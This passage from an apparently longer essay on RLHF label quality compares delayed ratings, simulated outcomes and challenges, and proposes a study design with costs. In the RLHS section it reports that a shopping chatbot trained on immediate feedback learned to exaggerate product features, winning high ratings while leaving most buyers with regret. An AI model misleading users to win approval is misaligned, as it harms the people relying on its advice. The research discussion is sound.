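Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, a browser extension that collects a second rating of a chatbot's response when the user might have learned something since the first. When someone talks to a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel or homework, BITE asks them to rate the response from 1 to 5 in several respects. It then looks for an email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares many words with the conversation. When one appears, BITE shows the original prompt and response with a summary of related activity, and asks whether the person would now rate the response differently.

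Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Most of the captured interactions were about homework.

| Aspect of the response | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
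| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

People generally rated the responses lower the second time, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. Even that result is fragile, because with five independent tests, at least one would come out below 0.05 by chance about 23% of the time. The p-value of 0.068 for clarity is also odd, since 29 ratings fell and none rose, which would be nearly impossible by chance if the ratings were independent. It makes more sense if the test compared averages for each of the eight participants.

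The interviews are more informative about why people changed their ratings. Some had seen how the advice turned out. One participant cooked a recipe from a chatbot, needed YouTube for the confusing parts, and ended up with less food than expected, though BITE had not collected ratings for that conversation. Others had checked the advice. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, and a colleague said the policy was no longer in force. The participant confirmed this elsewhere and lowered the rating.

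People also had to reconstruct what they had asked, which parts of the answer they had used, and what came of it. The study's questions affected this process. While filling in the surveys, one participant noticed that chatbots praise too readily, and became more critical of their feedback.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues report that participants attributed their revisions to such things and not to the passage of time alone. This is plausible, but the study had no group that only waited and answered again. One participant raised two ratings from "very" to "extremely" and credited having "more time to sit with it", but had also read several papers on the subject in the meantime. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was obvious once you know it.

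### Showing people the outcome without a wait

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, gave people information about outcomes within minutes. They were worried that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice can distort the prediction. Let $U(s)$ be how well things go for the person if the world is in state $s$. Let $b$ be the person's beliefs after the conversation, and let $P^W$ be a forecast from a *world model*, an AI model that predicts what will happen. In simplified form, the two ways of judging the advice are

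$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[U(s)].$$

A chatbot can raise the first value by making the person too optimistic about a product, but it can't raise the second this way if the engineers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The researchers therefore show evaluators a simulated outcome before collecting their ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

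To test the method, Liang and colleagues trained one version of a shopping chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Another AI model played the customer and supplied the feedback in both cases. The researchers then recruited 200 people to use one version or the other. Each person had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot about features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

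| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

True utility was −1 for an item that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable item scored up to 1, with a lower score if a cheaper one would also have met the requirement. The first chatbot was clearly worse, but people's immediate ratings did not reflect this. A buyer who never found out that the television was not 8K might have kept giving the same high rating for months.

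The median session took 4 minutes and 54 seconds, so people did not need a long wait to change their minds. The theory behind the method also concerns how much of the outcome people see, not how long they wait. Suppose each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and evaluators see $N$ steps. The unseen steps can then distort a comparison between two chatbots by at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 31% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty steps, all of which a good simulation could show in an afternoon.

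### Time compared with information

In the shopping study, information about the outcome lowered the average rating of the worse chatbot by more than a point within five minutes. With BITE, a two-day delay combined with new information lowered trust by 0.38 points. The sizes of these drops aren't comparable, because the questions differed and training on immediate feedback had taught the shopping chatbot to exaggerate. Still, the two studies suggest that a delay is useful mainly because people may learn something during it. If engineers can supply the same information directly, they may not need to wait.

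To establish this, a study would need a group that waits and learns nothing. The three-day repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* come closest, because the researchers supplied no outcomes or arguments, but nobody repeated the comparisons after ten minutes to show how many of the changes were slips. The shopping study also contains part of the answer, because people who bought nothing gave a second rating without learning anything new. A separate average for them would show how much difference asking twice makes by itself.

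Seeing outcomes is also of limited help in deciding what to value. Liang and colleagues told each participant what to look for, so participants could learn in hindsight whether the television had 8K resolution, but not whether 8K resolution was worth wanting. Hindsight corrects mistakes like that of the patient who asks for the wrong pill. It helps less with Bob's sentences for theft, because he could learn everything that follows from ten years in prison and still have to decide how much suffering a theft of $1,000 deserves.

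### Is a later standpoint a better one?

Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement condition requires that a person, judging by their preferences at a later time $T$, not be too dissatisfied with what happened compared with the readily available alternatives. A delayed label roughly measures this. When a BITE user rates a chatbot's travel advice again after booking, the second rating partly reflects whether they would rather have had different advice.

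There is some reason to defer to the later self, who often knows more and has to live with the results. Both advantages come from what the person has experienced, and the date adds nothing to them. When Priya voted for the donkeys after forgetting the charities' accounts, she was less informed than she had been earlier.

Some of the research that Kanwal and Tran review shows that preferences can change without the person learning anything. Many people who are offered €100 in 30 days or €110 in 31 days choose to wait the extra day, but some of them take the €100 when day 30 arrives. They endorse taking the €100 if $T$ is day 30, but if $T$ is day 60, they may wish they had waited as they first planned. Kanwal and Tran accept that their condition depends on the choice of $T$, and mention requiring endorsement over a period instead. That would reduce the influence of a single impatient day,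 but it wouldn't help if the person's judgment got steadily worse throughout the period.

Acting on a choice can also make people like it more. This happens most often when the original preference was weak, which is when a second label would be most useful. If Ines nearly chose B but went on trip A, she may later rate A highly partly because she chose it. Her second label would then be less independent of the first than we would expect after two weeks.

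Kanwal and Tran require more than endorsement. One of their conditions, *bounded influence*, limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. Another, *epistemic integrity*, requires that the system not be expected to increase the factual errors behind those preferences. These conditions rule out some of the worst ways to obtain a person's approval, but they do not ensure that the later standpoint is better, since a person can become lazier or more tired without becoming more mistaken.

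They acknowledge that measuring endorsement involves "substantive normative commitments". Engineers who defer to a later label need some reason besides the passage of time to think that the person's judgment improved. Ines's discovery that a hotel had closed is such a reason.

### What a delay does to 1,000 labels

To see how much a delay might improve a dataset, suppose engineers have 1,000 labels. Of these, 500 are robust. Another 200 are unexamined, meaning the labelers would probably change them on reflection but have had no occasion to reflect. Another 100 are entrenched, and the last 200 are fleeting, the result of a mood or a hurried click.

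The engineers ask everyone again after two weeks and keep the labels that match the first answers. People repeat 95% of the robust, unexamined and entrenched labels, and half of the fleeting ones. The engineers then give the people whose labels remain a good opposing argument, and keep the labels they stick with. People stick with 90% of robust labels, since they occasionally misread an argument or fall for a weak one. They stick with 95% of entrenched labels, and 30% of unexamined and fleeting labels.

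| | Robust | Unexamined | Entrenched | Fleeting | Total | Robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After the delay | 475 | 190 | 95 | 100 | 860 | 55% |
| After the challenge | 428 | 57 | 90 | 30 | 605 | 71% |

The delay removes 140 labels and raises the robust share by only five percentage points. All of that gain comes from removing fleeting labels. The ratio of robust to unexamined labels stays at five to two because people repeat both kinds equally often.

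A delay helps more when the data are noisier. If 600 of the 1,000 labels were fleeting and the rest divided as before, the robust share would rise from 25% to 35%. Some real data are very noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes an annotator who rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Asking again is a good way to find labels like these.

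The challenge has a much larger effect than the delay because it removes most of the unexamined labels. If the engineers had skipped the delay and challenged all 1,000 labels at the same survival rates, they would have kept 665, of which 68% were robust. Adding the two-week wait to the challenge raises the robust share by about three percentage points and reduces the number of labels kept by 60.

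But the challenge also raises the entrenched share, from 11% to 15%. People who ignore arguments can't be misled by bad ones, so their labels survive slightly more often than robust labels do. More challenges of the same kind would raise the share further. After ten, about 166 robust labels, 57 entrenched labels and almost no others would remain, so the entrenched share would be about a quarter. As the earlier calculation for stubborn labelers showed, a long run of survived challenges can't rule out that someone had decided not to change their mind.

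To remove the entrenched labels, the engineers can use the altered-facts test that Ruth and Hugo took. Suppose 85% of the people with robust labels switch when their own reason favors the other option, along with 10% of those with entrenched labels, 70% of those with unexamined labels and 50% of those with fleeting ones. If the engineers keep only the labels of people who switched, 427 labels remain, of which about 85% are robust and 2% entrenched.

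The exact percentages depend on made-up rates, but the direction of the result does not, because entrenched labels survive delays and arguments at least as well as robust ones and, by definition, respond less to reasons. The check also wrongly discards 64 robust labels from people who misunderstood the altered case or had a second reason they hadn't mentioned.

### What a repeated label establishes

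Suppose Ines chooses itinerary A both times. The engineers then know that she chose A over B on 3 March, and again on 17 March with her first answer hidden. This is useful evidence that her first label was not a slip or a passing mood. In the example with 1,000 labels, a repeat raises the probability that a label is not fleeting from 80% to 88%. The engineers still don't know whether she thought about the choice in between, or whether she would have switched if she had learned something bad about A.

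They also don't know how she understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time as one mark of a genuine preference, along with stability under rewording, a link to real choices and agreement with related attitudes. But they concede that consistency checks miss people who misread a question the same way every time. If engineers ask which answer is more "helpful" and a labeler takes this to mean "informative", the labels will be stable but will measure something the engineers didn't ask about.

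### What a filter throws away

A filter that keeps only repeated labels discards every change of mind, including justified ones. The BITE user who lowered the rating of ChatGPT's answer had a good reason, having found out that the workplace policy was no longer in force. If engineers drop both ratings because they conflict, they lose the only one that took account of the facts.

Annotators may also improve with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at adolescents. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks on about 174 others, then labeled the first 30 again from scratch. On average, people kept 65% of their technique labels. They often replaced broad, intuitive categories with more specific ones. They kept 41% of their "liking"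 labels, and the most common replacement was the technique called "labeling".

Some of the disagreement between the two rounds of labels looks like learning, because the second set was slightly better for training AI models. With 30 examples from the second set, a model's overlap with the labels on the other dialogues was 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.521 using the first set. Markiewicz and colleagues point out that perfect agreement between the two rounds would have ruled out any gain in competence.

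The improvement is small, however, and the test slightly favors the later labels. The same annotators had labeled the other dialogues shortly before they started the second round, so the second set may have matched their recent habits better. They had also attended a session after the first round to clear up misunderstandings. Experts changed their labels less than the other annotators did but showed more signs of improvement, so more change was not a sign of more learning.

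*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a larger shift. Two annotators scored how subjective 250 texts were, and later scored them again. Their agreement with each other was low at first, but their second scores correlated at 0.678, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second scores. Both annotators had moved toward a shared standard, and their scores changed most on the texts they had disagreed about most. If the shared standard was better, a filter that kept only repeated judgments would have removed much of the improvement.

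Filtering can also change whose judgments count. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently annotators rated the harmfulness of similar prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A system trained on the filtered labels would probably be stricter. This may be an improvement, but someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

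The kidney-allocation study suggests a similar bias, because a filter would remove more choices from people who kept weighing many facts than from people who settled on one fact.

### A design that separates time from reflection

A better protocol would vary the delay and the challenge independently. The engineers collect one label from each of 800 people and assign them at random to four groups of 200:

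| | Asked again after ten minutes | Asked again after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Best arguments on both sides | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Everyone does an unrelated task just before the second question, and the options appear in a new order. Groups 3 and 4 also read the arguments at this point, with equal space for each side. People who didn't see the first answers should choose the arguments.

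The changes in group 1 estimate how often people slip or waver when nothing has happened. This will be a slight underestimate, because some people will remember their first answer. If group 2 changes more than group 1, the extra changes come from the wait and whatever happened during it. If group 3 changes more than group 1, the extra changes come from the arguments. Group 4 shows whether arguments have a different effect after two weeks. They might have more effect then, for instance, if people who have just answered feel committed to what they said.

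With 200 people in each group, the engineers could distinguish a 14% rate of change from a 5% rate. They could tell whether the arguments work differently after a delay only if the difference were large, because that comparison would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The engineers could invite group 3 back after two weeks to see whether changes caused by arguments last. If they then showed the group the same arguments again, they would also learn whether people who had gone back to their first answer had just forgotten the reasons, as Priya did. A fifth group could see simulated outcomes without any arguments, which would separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of hearing arguments.

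After the second answer, everyone gives a reason and takes the altered-facts test. In one case, the facts are changed so that their reason supports the opposite answer, and in another, only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the name of the airline. Only this part of the design can distinguish a robust label from an entrenched one.

Half of the people in each group should also give a reason with their first answer. The engineers can then compare what people thought at the time with what they think later, without relying on memory. Health researchers have the same difficulty when patients' answers change because their standards have changed. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* warns that people who look back may misremember, or describe the change they assume must have happened, and that an interview can produce reports of change. Only half of the people should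 give a reason the first time because doing so can also affect the choice, and any difference between the two halves would show how large that effect is.

The pay for all this would be modest. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid participants $14 an hour. At that rate, with rough guesses for the time each part takes, the main design would cost:

| Part | Time | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| First and second answers, 800 people | 4 minutes each | $747 |
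| Arguments, 400 people | 5 minutes each | $467 |
| Two altered cases, 800 people | 4 minutes each | $747 |
| Reasons, 1,200 in total | 1 minute each | $280 |
| Total | 160 hours | $2,240 |

This is about six times the $373 needed to collect only the first answers. Preparation is the harder part, because somebody has to write fair arguments and believable altered cases for every question. For 20 questions, each answered by 40 people, this might take a few weeks of skilled work. The engineers would also have to recruit extra people for groups 2 and 4, since some won't come back. Those who do may be unusually conscientious.

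Real outcomes cost more than simulated ones. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid their eight participants $40 to $100 each, or $4.50 to $11 per pair of ratings. Liang and colleagues paid $1.10 for a session that included an immediate rating, a simulated outcome and a second rating. But a simulation includes only the consequences that somebody thought to simulate, and would probably have missed the disappointing size of the recipe.

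No company would do this for every label, and none needs to, because the four groups show how often answers to a particular kind of question change, and why. If people's choices between travel itineraries hardly change after arguments, and respond sensibly to altered cases, immediate labels are probably good enough for travel. If their judgments about criminal sentences often change after arguments but rarely after two quiet weeks, the engineers should spend their money on arguments rather than on waiting.
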